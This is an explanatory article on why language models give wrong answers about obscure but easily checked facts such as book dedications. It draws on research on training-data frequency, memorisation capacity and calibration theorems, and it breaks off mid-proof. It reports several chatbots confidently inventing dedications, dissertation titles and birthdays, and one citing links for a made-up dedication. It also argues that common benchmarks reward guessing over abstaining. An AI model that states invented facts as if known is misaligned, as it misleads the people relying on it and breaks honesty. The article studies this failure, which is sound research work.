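# Obscure but checkable facts as a test of what language models know

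## What makes a fact obscure but easy to check

A fact is a good test of what a language model knows if it rarely appears in the model's training text but a person can check it in a minute with the right document open. Examples include the person to whom an author dedicated a book, the title of a scholar's dissertation, and the year a small museum opened. Models often answer such questions with a specific name or date that is wrong, and the error is easy to prove. Famous facts are of little use because current models get nearly all of them right, and so are disputed ones, because graders disagree about the answers.

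The science-fiction novelist John Scalzi tried an informal version of such a test in December 2025 and described it in a blog post, "A Dedicated Fact-Failing Machine". He asked several AI products to whom his 2018 novel *The Consuming Fire* is dedicated, then asked Google's Gemini about books by three other authors. Several of the products got the dedication wrong, and ChatGPT made up the text of a dedication and cited two links. When Scalzi announced the post on social media, a reader named Martha Bridegam replied that Google's AI had given wrong answers about the dedication of Don Marquis's *archy and mehitabel* collection, which is dedicated to "babs".

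All of these questions are easy for anyone holding the book. This makes the errors interesting, and the explanation has to start from this fact.

### Cheap to verify, seldom repeated

How easy a fact is to verify is separate from how many texts repeat it. The dedication of *The Consuming Fire* is easy to verify because it sits in the front pages of the book. Goodreads' *John Scalzi* page lists 34 editions of the novel and 37,404 reader ratings, so a great many people have had access to the answer, but hardly any of them had a reason to type it out. Reviews discuss the plot and interviews name the author, while the dedication mostly appears only in the book itself. Printing ten thousand identical copies lets ten thousand readers check the dedication, but it adds at most a text or two to a model's training data, and only if the book is included at all.

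A low-salience fact is on record where anyone can check it but is seldom repeated in other text. Such facts belong to the long tail, the many facts that each appear only a few times in training text. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that do not exist, describes it as well established that models fabricate more about a concept the rarer it is in training data. That claim is about rare concepts, but a low-salience fact can be a rare detail about a concept that is not itself rare, such as a novel with 37,404 ratings.

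There is decent evidence that rare facts are not necessarily harder to check. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents mention both the thing asked about in a standard quiz-like question and the answer. Models did worst on the questions with the fewest such documents, but human raters, who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, did best on those questions. The researchers scored each rater against four others. They suggest that the raters did better because questions about rare things tend to be simpler and the articles they had to read were shorter. So the models' low scores on rare facts do not mean that the questions were harder in themselves.

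Looking up a fact can still take a lot of work, depending on who or what does it. *Thanking the World* (2024) studied whom students thank in their theses, using acknowledgments extracted from scanned files. The researchers downloaded more than 4,000 library science theses and wrote a script to find the right section, which worked for about a third of them. They extracted more by hand and ended with 1,252. In a log from *JevGPT* (2026), an AI research agent reads a scanned thesis line by line, looking for its acknowledgments. One line is only scanning noise, and at step 45 the agent is still trying new search queries. By contrast, an agent in *G-ReAct* (2026) found the wording of the dedication in Stephen King's *Gerald's Game* in one round of searching, because someone had transcribed the book's front matter. For a test of memory, the effort that matters is that of the person who writes the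 answer key, who has to look up the answer only once per question.

An easy check is also of little use if the records disagree. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, or whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Every question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and two people had to arrive at that answer independently. Even so, they estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. For example, reputable sites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in two different years. Dedications mostly avoid this problem, because the book itself is the authority on what its dedication says.

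### The parts of a fact

*The Consuming Fire* is a well-known book with an obscure dedication. A simple fact, such as whom the book is dedicated to, has a subject, an attribute and a value. The subject is what the question is about (the novel), the attribute is what the question asks for (its dedicatee), and the value is the answer (the person named). For the same three parts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the terms entity, attribute and value, and *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses subject, relationship and object.

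Fact frequency is the number of training documents that state the fact, including all three of its parts. Subject popularity is how much people have written about the subject, whether or not they mention the attribute. Subject popularity is far easier to measure. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses monthly Wikipedia page views, which anyone can look up. Measuring fact frequency requires searching the training text, which many developers keep private.

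Counting mentions of a subject is convenient, but it can mislead when the fact in question is rarely stated. Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer. Over the whole set of questions, these counts tracked the models' accuracy. The relationship disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, so rarely stated facts were no easier for the models to answer when the subject was popular. Obscurity also depends on the attribute, because people discuss some attributes of a thing much more than others, according to *When Not to Trust Language Models*. A novel's author, for example, can be mentioned often and its dedicatee hardly ever.

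A useful test fact should also be hard to guess. Li gives the example of Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university, which began in 2014. A model can't work out that year by reasoning. Without any memory of it, a model could narrow the founding date to a plausible range, perhaps 1500 to 2025, but that would leave about 500 candidates, or roughly 9 bits of information ($\log_2 500 \approx 9$). A person's nationality, by contrast, can often be guessed from their name alone. For a novel's dedication, "the author's spouse" is almost always a reasonable guess, so getting that right is weak evidence of memory, while correctly giving an unusual name is strong evidence.

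Page numbers seem ideal because they are trivial to check with the book open, almost never repeated elsewhere and very hard to guess. The question does need to name an edition, which matters for a novel that has 34 of them. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) excluded page numbers and publishing details from *AA-Omniscience*, their benchmark of 6,000 questions, and rejected a question about the exact date on which someone last modified the documentation of the programming language Python. They wanted to measure knowledge that is useful at work, which is a fair reason for a benchmark meant to guide buyers. Someone who only wants to find the limits of a model's memory can still use page numbers, since useless facts reveal those limits as well as useful ones do.

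### Two questions for a model

In pretraining, a language model is trained to predict a large body of text, which contains most of the facts it will ever learn. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people, including whether it responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that developers often use post-training to reduce false statements, with only partial success.

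Testing what these stages have left in the model requires closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory, with no web search or documents. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines factual knowledge in the same way, as the ability to answer short questions correctly without external tools. "Knowing" in this sense refers only to the model's behavior, not to what goes on inside it.

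A response can be correct, partly correct, wrong or an abstention. Jackson and colleagues illustrate these categories with a question about the heat content of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but too coarse, and "28.0" is wrong. The model abstains if it replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a source. If it gives a specific wrong answer as if it knew, that is a confabulation, which many papers call a hallucination.

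These outcomes let a test measure both whether a model knows a fact and whether it abstains when it doesn't. The two are surprisingly independent. In 2024, Wei and colleagues tested two small models on SimpleQA, among others, and both have long since been overtaken. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered only 8.6% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku only 5.1%. But GPT-4o mini abstained on 0.9% of the questions and got 90.5% wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 75.3% and got 19.6% wrong. A table of correct answers alone would have made the two models look nearly identical. A ranking can also change depending on how much credit the test gives for abstaining.

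A model's knowledge boundary separates the facts it can reliably state from those it cannot, and a single subject can have facts on both sides. Li has for years asked new models about Hackergame, a contest whose challenges have idiosyncratic Chinese titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest, which Li could confirm in the official archive.

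In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which dates from 2001. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005. Llama, Meta's model, gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, though each title was plausible for a machine-learning researcher. None of the models searched the web or declined to answer.

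### How far Scalzi's test goes

Scalzi's test is too limited to support his conclusion that people should trust AI to get facts right "not much at all". It covered the dedications of a handful of books, all chosen by one novelist, which is too few to estimate an error rate for dedications, let alone for facts in general. It also didn't include questions about better-known details of the same books, so there is no way to tell whether the dedications in particular caused the errors.

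Asking a question several times helps separate stable errors from random ones, which a single response cannot do. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Because the dates differ, they look like guesses rather than a mistaken belief. Calderon and colleagues collect eight responses to every question for this sort of reason.

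The more serious problem with using these answers to measure what a model remembers is that some of the products could search the web. ChatGPT's invented dedication came with links, so the error may have come from the model's memory, its choice of pages or its reading of them, and it's impossible to tell which from the answer alone. Scalzi's complaint about the products still stands, because the source of the error hardly matters to someone who just wants to know who the dedicatee is.

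Search can also make a model appear to recognize what it doesn't know. Another commenter on Scalzi's announcement asked Kagi Assistant, a search company's AI product, the same question. It replied that it could not work out the answer and that AI was known to get the question wrong. That reply would earn credit as an abstention, but the warning came from a page about the test on Scalzi's own blog. Because that page is online, anyone repeating the experiment needs to ask about a different book.

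## How recall rises with repetition in training text

The more training documents state a fact, the more likely a language model is to answer a question about it correctly. Researchers showed this for real training text in 2022 and 2023, using models that are now outdated. Experiments with invented facts have since explained much of the pattern, because experimenters can control exactly how often each one appears in the training text. A handful of mentions is usually too few for a model to recall a fact reliably, and most dedications are probably mentioned no more often than that.

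### Counting the documents behind a fact

For a question about where the poet Dante was born, Kandpal and colleagues could count the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used this count because people can word the fact in too many ways for a search to find every document that states it. To find the mentions, they used an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches each one to an entry in a database of people, places and things. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of training text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

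This method overcounts the documents that state a fact. The researchers took 300 questions, picked one of the counted documents for each and read it. Only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question. Another 27% had something relevant, such as the name of the Chrysler Building's architect but not that it was the world's tallest brick building in 1930. The remaining 40% were not useful. At that rate, about three in ten counted documents state the fact.

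One of the models they tested was BLOOM, an open model whose largest version has 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, it answered about 25% correctly when the count was around ten documents and more than 55% when it was around 10,000. Most TriviaQA questions have counts between 100 and 100,000, so the typical question in this study is about something covered in far more documents than a dedication is.

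Rare facts might also be harder for models for some other reason, which could explain the correlation. To check, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large web dataset. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document they had counted for those questions (about 30% of C4), and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model already did badly on them.

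The second model also got 30% less training, which made it slightly worse overall but is unlikely to explain such an uneven drop. The experiment is good evidence that documents cause recall of well-covered facts. It is much weaker evidence on whether three mentions are better than none, because the first model's accuracy on rarely mentioned facts was already low.

Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would need to be to do well on rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training text, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its parameter count. They extended the line to human accuracy, which it reached at more than $10^{18}$ parameters, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as $10^{15}$. The higher figure is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, and the line is based on models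 that differ in size by a factor of only about 300.

It also assumes that developers would change only the model's size. The researchers considered adding more data but expected it to help little. They had counted documents for the same questions in five datasets, and the rank correlations between datasets ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one large collection of text tends to be rare in the others too.

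### Popular subjects and obscure ones

Other researchers sorted questions by the popularity of their subjects instead of counting documents. PopQA, the set of 14,000 questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, covers 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's director. The best version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 35% of them correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, while an open model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and one with 20 billion scored 16%. Larger models did better on PopQA overall, but nearly all of the improvement came from questions about popular subjects.

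This seems to conflict with BLOOM's steady gains on rare facts. One likely reason is that the two studies defined "rare" differently. Kandpal and colleagues count a fact with 90 supporting documents as rare, but it may be much better covered than anything in PopQA's bottom 4,000. Even the 15% to 19% may overstate what the models knew, because they often gave the most common answer, such as "red" for a question about color, and sometimes guessed a country from the look of a name.

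Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, examined wrong answers as well as right ones. They wrote 18,171 questions from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge, and split the subjects by popularity into three groups that each received a third of the total attention, measured for films by IMDb votes. Votes were so concentrated on a few films that the least popular group contained over 99.9% of them. The researchers told each model to answer briefly, or to reply "unsure" if it was not confident.

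| Model and measure | Most popular subjects | Middle group | Least popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4: wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4: wrong, as a share of answers given | 37% | 37% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B: correct | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B: wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 70B: wrong, as a share of answers given | 65% | 71% | 86% |

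Both models were less accurate about obscure subjects than about famous ones, but only Llama 2 also gave more wrong answers about them. GPT-4 gave fewer because it replied "unsure" more often, so the claim that models confabulate most on obscure facts is false for GPT-4 in this test.

A weaker version of the claim does hold. Both models' answers were more likely to be wrong when the subject was obscure. The table shows wrong answers as a share of all the answers each model actually gave. For example, GPT-4 was asked where the computer scientist Josef Kittler received his doctorate, in a question that included the title of his thesis. It answered the University of Surrey, but the right answer is Cambridge.

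Sun and colleagues also found no consistent difference in difficulty between unusual and common attributes. GPT-4 did better on common attributes (42.9%, against 36.8% on unusual ones), while ChatGPT did worse (18.6% against 22.3%). This doesn't show that a book's dedicatee is as easy to recall as its author. The researchers ranked attributes by how many entries they have in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and they point out that the entries for unusual attributes often belong to famous subjects. An attribute can therefore be rare in DBpedia but widely discussed where it does apply. Dedications are different because a great many books have one but hardly anyone writes about it.

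### How many exposures a fact needs

With real text, it is hard to know how many times a model has been trained on a fact. Each time is an exposure, whether the document is new or repeated. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) controlled exposures exactly by training small models only on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The place of work followed from the employer, but the researchers drew the other details at random, so none of them could help a model predict another.

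Random facts also let them measure knowledge in bits. The number of possible combinations of details for one person, including a choice of pronoun, is

$$2 \times (12 \times 28 \times 200) \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \approx 2^{47.6},$$

where the part in brackets counts birth dates and the other numbers count cities, universities, fields and employers. A model that knows everything about a person, given the name, therefore holds 47.6 bits about them. By checking how well each model predicted these details, the researchers could work out how many bits it had stored.

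The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. The 2-bit rate held for several designs and for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters. At that rate, one person's details take up about 24 parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

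A dedication takes little capacity to store. Picking one name from a billion equally likely names takes about 30 bits, or about 15 parameters at two bits per parameter. Models miss dedications because the training text doesn't repeat them enough, not because a single one takes up too much room.

Competition from other text makes the shortage worse. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with useless text, so that only one training word in eight came from the biographies. At 100 exposures, the amount of useful knowledge the model stored fell by a factor of 20. At 300 exposures, it was still lower by a factor of 3 than what a model trained without the useless text stored at 100, and at 1,000 exposures it was lower by a factor of 1.3. The loss was thus severe for less repeated facts but fairly small for well-repeated ones. Putting a marker in front of the useful text,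 similar to the site address that comes with a web page, cut the twentyfold loss to about twofold.

These experiments used very small models and mostly tested 100 exposures or more, so they do not directly show what happens to a fact that appears three times. Later work has revised the capacity figure but not its scale. Li cites a 2025 estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Li also cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need roughly a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes through the data.

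By extrapolating BLOOM's trend, Kandpal and colleagues arrived at a quintillion parameters, a million times the previous figure. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that repetition can substitute for a very large increase in model size.

### Why a rare fact fades between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learned and forgot individual facts. They started from partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into OLMo's ordinary training text. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, either word for word or in paraphrase.

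A training step is one update to the model's parameters, made here after each batch of about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of certain test sentences. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some reworded them, and some could be completed only by combining several statements.

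The probability of the right ending jumped soon after each exposure and then fell. Training on a passage adjusts the model's parameters to make the passage's words more likely. Later steps adjust the same parameters to suit other text, which undoes part of the gain. Most of the loss comes early, with the model losing about as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The new gain adds to the old only if the fact reappears before the old gain is gone.

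A small example uses numbers close to what Chang and colleagues measured in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, a third of the way through its training, for passages repeated word for word. Call the gain from one exposure one unit. The part left after $t$ steps is roughly

$$R(t) = 1.1 - 0.25\,\log_{10} t.$$

Suppose 60% of the gain from an exposure is left after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000, 10% after 10,000, and none after about 25,000. Suppose also that gains from different exposures fade separately and add up, and that the model answers correctly whenever the total is at least one unit.

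If a fact appears every 1,000 steps, 0.35 units remain just before its second exposure. The total rises to 0.62 before the third (0.35 from the newer exposure and 0.27 from the older), 0.86 before the fourth and 1.05 before the fifth. From then on, the model can answer at any time. If a fact appears every 30,000 steps, nothing remains when it returns, so its hundredth exposure helps no more than its first. The model gets it right only if asked soon after an exposure, and training for longer at the same spacing would not change this.

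Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still build up knowledge of a fact. In the example, it is 25,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens. The most fully trained version of OLMo they used had processed 1.5 trillion tokens, so a fact spread evenly through that text would have to appear about 14 times for the exposures to add up.

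That figure of 14 is very rough. The researchers followed the forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, then extended the line some 17 times further to estimate the threshold. Across the conditions they tried with the 7-billion-parameter model, the estimated threshold ran from about 70 billion tokens to more than a trillion. When they trained the model on batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimate fell to a few billion. They also measured probabilities and never tested whether the model could answer a question.

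Real facts do not seem to have a sharp cutoff either, since BLOOM correctly answered a quarter of the questions that had only about ten relevant documents. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Mentions also come in clusters, so a rare fact can still appear several times close together. Larger models gain more from each exposure, as Chang and colleagues found by comparing the 7-billion-parameter and 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo. However, a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion.

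The timing of exposures may matter as well as their number. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies, worded differently each time, and found that learning happened in three phases. At first the models learned only which answers were common, such as which universities appeared most often. They then stopped improving for a while, and this plateau lasted longer when the data described more people. They began to connect particular people with their details only after the plateau.

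During the pause, the model was learning to look back at a person's name when predicting a detail about them. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a fresh model while forcing it to use the attention patterns (which earlier words to draw on) of a model that had already finished the pause. The fresh model learned without a pause. They conclude that a model does not retain individual facts it sees before it has developed these patterns. Some of a rare fact's few appearances can therefore come too early in training for the model to retain the fact from them.

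When a few people appeared far more often than the rest, the models got through the pause sooner, because they had enough repetition to learn how to recall facts. But they then took longer to learn about the people who appeared least often, since those people made up less of the text. The best results came from training on a small group of people first and on everyone equally afterwards.

The same study found that as soon as the models began to learn real details about people, they also began making confident wrong predictions about people who were not in their training text, though with less confidence than for people who were. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this. This loss helps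 explain why developers rarely fill gaps in a model's knowledge by training it further on the missing facts.

### Why rewording teaches more than copying

A model can memorize a text and still fail to answer questions about it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), an earlier paper in the same series, gives the example of a model that correctly completes the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but cannot say which city Lincoln was born in. Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately produced this failure by training models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then training them to answer questions about half of the people and testing them on the other half.

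The results depended almost entirely on whether the wording varied. In a companion paper, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models that had seen one fixed biography per person answered 9.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 96.6% for models that had seen five biographies of each person with varied wording and sentence order.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked inside the models to find out why. Training on varied biographies linked nearly all of a person's details to the name, one of the few things all the versions share. When a model was trained on a single fixed version, the details were instead spread across the words of the whole text. A question supplies the name but not the rest of the biography, so a model trained this way lacks the words it needs to recall the details.

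This makes dedications harder to recall, because every copy of *The Consuming Fire* prints the same words in the same place, after the same title page. Developers usually remove duplicate documents from training text, and if several copies survive, they give the model more training in continuing the front matter, which may leave the dedication encoded but not recalled. A dedication is also often a short line such as "For my parents", which does not name the book. A single blog post explaining whom the author dedicated the book to, and why, probably improves recall more than another ten copies of the page.

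Repeating a passage word for word works better in a model trained on ordinary text than Allen-Zhu and Li's laboratory result suggests. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, ten identical copies at first raised the probability of the right ending more than ten paraphrases did, even in reworded test sentences. The gain from the copies then faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the probability was about the same with either method. Their model, OLMo, had already been trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models had been trained only on biographies.

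Allen-Zhu and Li found two other ways around the problem. Training on varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, also improved answers about people with only one biography each. Mixing questions and answers into the main training, instead of saving them for later, raised accuracy with one fixed biography to 86.6%. Similarly to the celebrity result, a model that has read plenty of discussion of famous dedications might get better at using an obscure one it has seen once. Nobody seems to have tested this on dedications.

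### Search as a remedy

A model does not need to have memorized a fact if it can look it up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones, as the human raters had. Models that got their paragraphs from a simple keyword search also did better than the same models working from memory, and the gain was largest on rare facts.

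Search can also make answers worse. *When Not to Trust Language Models* compared GPT-3's answers to the PopQA questions with and without a paragraph from a search system. Adding the paragraph turned a wrong answer into a right one for 17% of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one for 10%. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where search helped but only 14% of those where it hurt, so when search hurt, the model had usually dropped a correct answer from memory to follow an irrelevant page.

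Searching mostly hurt GPT-3's answers about popular subjects, which it could already answer questions about without searching. The researchers therefore let it search only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold. The best setup of this kind scored 46.5%, 5.3 percentage points higher than any setup that handled every question the same way.

Obscure names are also hard for search systems. Many modern ones convert a question and each page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then look for the closest match. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such systems with a keyword search on PopQA. For questions about the rarest subjects, the keyword search returned the right answer in its first ten passages 62.6% of the time, against 55.0% for the best of the standard meaning-based systems. For the most common subjects, the figures were 53.8% for the keyword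 search and 89.9% for the best meaning-based system. Keyword search has the advantage of matching an unusual name letter for letter.

Training also helps. Zhang and colleagues further trained a meaning-based system on roughly 22,000 questions about obscure subjects, and it reached 74.5% on the rarest group. It still had trouble with unusual spellings.

None of this helps if the fact is not online, and for many books no one has typed out the front matter.

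### What has held for newer models

The link between popularity and recall has held. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, ran PopQA on three newer small open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 13% of the questions correctly with 4 billion parameters and 16% with 8 billion, and Meta's Llama 3 answered 24% with 8 billion. All three scores are well below the 35% that GPT-3 reached in 2022. The comparison is loose because GPT-3 was far larger and the two studies used different prompts. Still, better training methods have not made small models good at obscure facts.

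The most pessimistic early conclusion, that only an impossibly large model could learn rare facts, has held up less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly named nineteen challenges from a Chinese university's hacking contest, a kind of detail that the 2022 results implied models wouldn't recall for decades, if ever. One contest is no substitute for measuring accuracy by document count, which requires training text that developers of the largest models seldom publish. But models now recall rarer facts than a straight-line extrapolation from BLOOM's results suggested.

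Liu and colleagues also had each model produce several candidate answers, which they ranked by probability. The right answer was often on the list but not ranked first. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, it came first for 16% of the questions and appeared somewhere on the list for 37%. For Llama 3, the figures were 24% and 49%. Some of the additional correct answers must be luck, since several guesses at a color or a country will often include the right one.

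They attribute the rest to common facts crowding out rare ones. Suppose the training text states a thousand times that brand A's shoes are red, and only once that brand B's are blue. Ideally, the model would learn the probability of a color given both the brand and the fact that the question is about shoes. But it can do nearly as well in training by ignoring the brand and always predicting red, because the one case where this fails adds little to its total error. It then answers "red" when asked about brand B, even though it may have seen the right answer, because training did little to make it use that answer.

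## Why training leaves models guessing about facts seen once

In the shoe example, a common fact displaces a rare one, but that doesn't explain why models also answer when they have nothing to recall, instead of saying they don't know. Part of the reason is that pretraining produces models that make up plausible statements, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. Post-training could remove this habit, but most tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. The claim about pretraining rests on a theorem, while the claim about tests is an argument about incentives and has less direct evidence.

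### Estimating what the training text leaves out

A small training set might contain 20 documents, each of which states one person's birthday. Seven are about Albert Einstein, five about Marie Curie and four about Charles Darwin. The other four are obituaries of people whom no other document mentions. How likely is the next document of this kind to be about somebody new?

The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the probability that the next document will state a new fact. It divides the number of singletons, the facts that appear exactly once, by the number of documents. Here there are four singletons in 20 documents, so the estimate is 4/20, or 20%. This works because, if the documents are in random order, the last one adds a new fact only if none of the other 19 states the same fact. That is true only of the four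 obituaries, so the last document has a 4/20 chance of adding a new fact, and the next one to arrive should have about the same chance.

The algebra is short. If a document states fact $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of singletons among $n$ documents, divided by $n$, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side is also the expected probability that a new document states a fact missing from $n-1$ earlier ones. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the error of the estimate shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, however common or rare the individual facts are, so the estimate is crude with 20 documents but very close with billions.

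The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of documents, not by the number of different facts. In the example, four of the seven people (57%) appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20% because Einstein, Curie and Darwin account for most of the text.

Collecting more text does not necessarily lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of long-tailed data, a constant share of the items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, because new text brings new rare items. Removing duplicate documents can also turn a repeated fact into one that appears only once. The estimate also assumes that documents arrive independently, but some web pages copy one another.

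### Why a calibrated model makes up facts

Kalai and Vempala used the missing mass to calculate how often a calibrated base model (one that has only been pretrained) must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to the statements a model generates. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability, such as one in a million, each make up that same share of the statements in real text, on average. This is a modest requirement, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, even though their forecasts are useless for telling which days will be wet.

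A fact is arbitrary if nobody could work it out from rules or from the other facts in the training text. Birthdays and most dedications are arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a woman named Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because anyone who has learned how numbers work can confirm it without having read it.

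Suppose a calibrated model has learned from the 20 birthday documents and now writes more of them, with no prompt. About 20% of real documents contain birthdays the model has not seen, so it must include unseen birthdays in about 20% of its output to be calibrated. If it wrote only about the seven people in its training documents, it would give every unseen birthday a probability of zero. But the model has no information about which unseen birthdays are right. Each new person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so just under 20% of everything the model writes is false.

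With at least 99% probability, and if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the formal version is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The last term allows for sampling error and is negligible for large training sets. The fraction is also negligible for sandwich lunches, because the possible falsehoods vastly outnumber the facts. No general bound can be much stronger, because Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that errs no more often than the singleton rate. The model memorizes all the training facts and fills the missing share of its output with random unseen statements.

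The theorem concerns errors on facts the model never saw, not on singletons, which are used only to estimate how many unseen facts there are. A model could remember all four obituaries perfectly and still err 20% of the time. Real models also forget much of what they have seen once, as Chang and colleagues found, so their error rates on rare facts should be well above the theoretical minimum.

The theorem also fails to explain one of the best-known kinds of confabulation, invented references to books and articles. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear several times, on web pages and CVs and in indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically inevitable, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The theorem probably doesn't explain why three chatbots got the dissertation title wrong either, since a library catalog and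 a CV would both list it. It applies much better to dedications, many of which appear in one place or none.

### Generating statements and judging them

This form of the bound is not useful for birthdays. With 364 falsehoods for every fact, the fraction is 300/364, or 0.82, which more than cancels a singleton rate of 20%. Kalai and colleagues fixed this in 2025 with a more general argument that also covers questions and abstentions. They reasoned that generating statements without errors is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid.

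They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can take this test. It classes a statement as valid if the probability it gives that statement is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of false output then satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

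Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). The fraction is the number of valid responses divided by the number of possible errors. A question about a birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 possible errors, so the fraction is about 0.5%.

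The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they appear in real text. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small. If a model gave these statements too much total probability, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, and training is designed to find such improvements.

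The proof takes only a few lines. Let $A$ be the set of statements above the threshold, $p$ the probabilities in real text and $\hat{p}$ the model's. Since each kind of item makes up half the test, doubling the misjudged share gives

$$2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = \big(1-p(A)\big) + \frac{|A\cap\mathcal{E}|}{|\mathcal{E}|},$$

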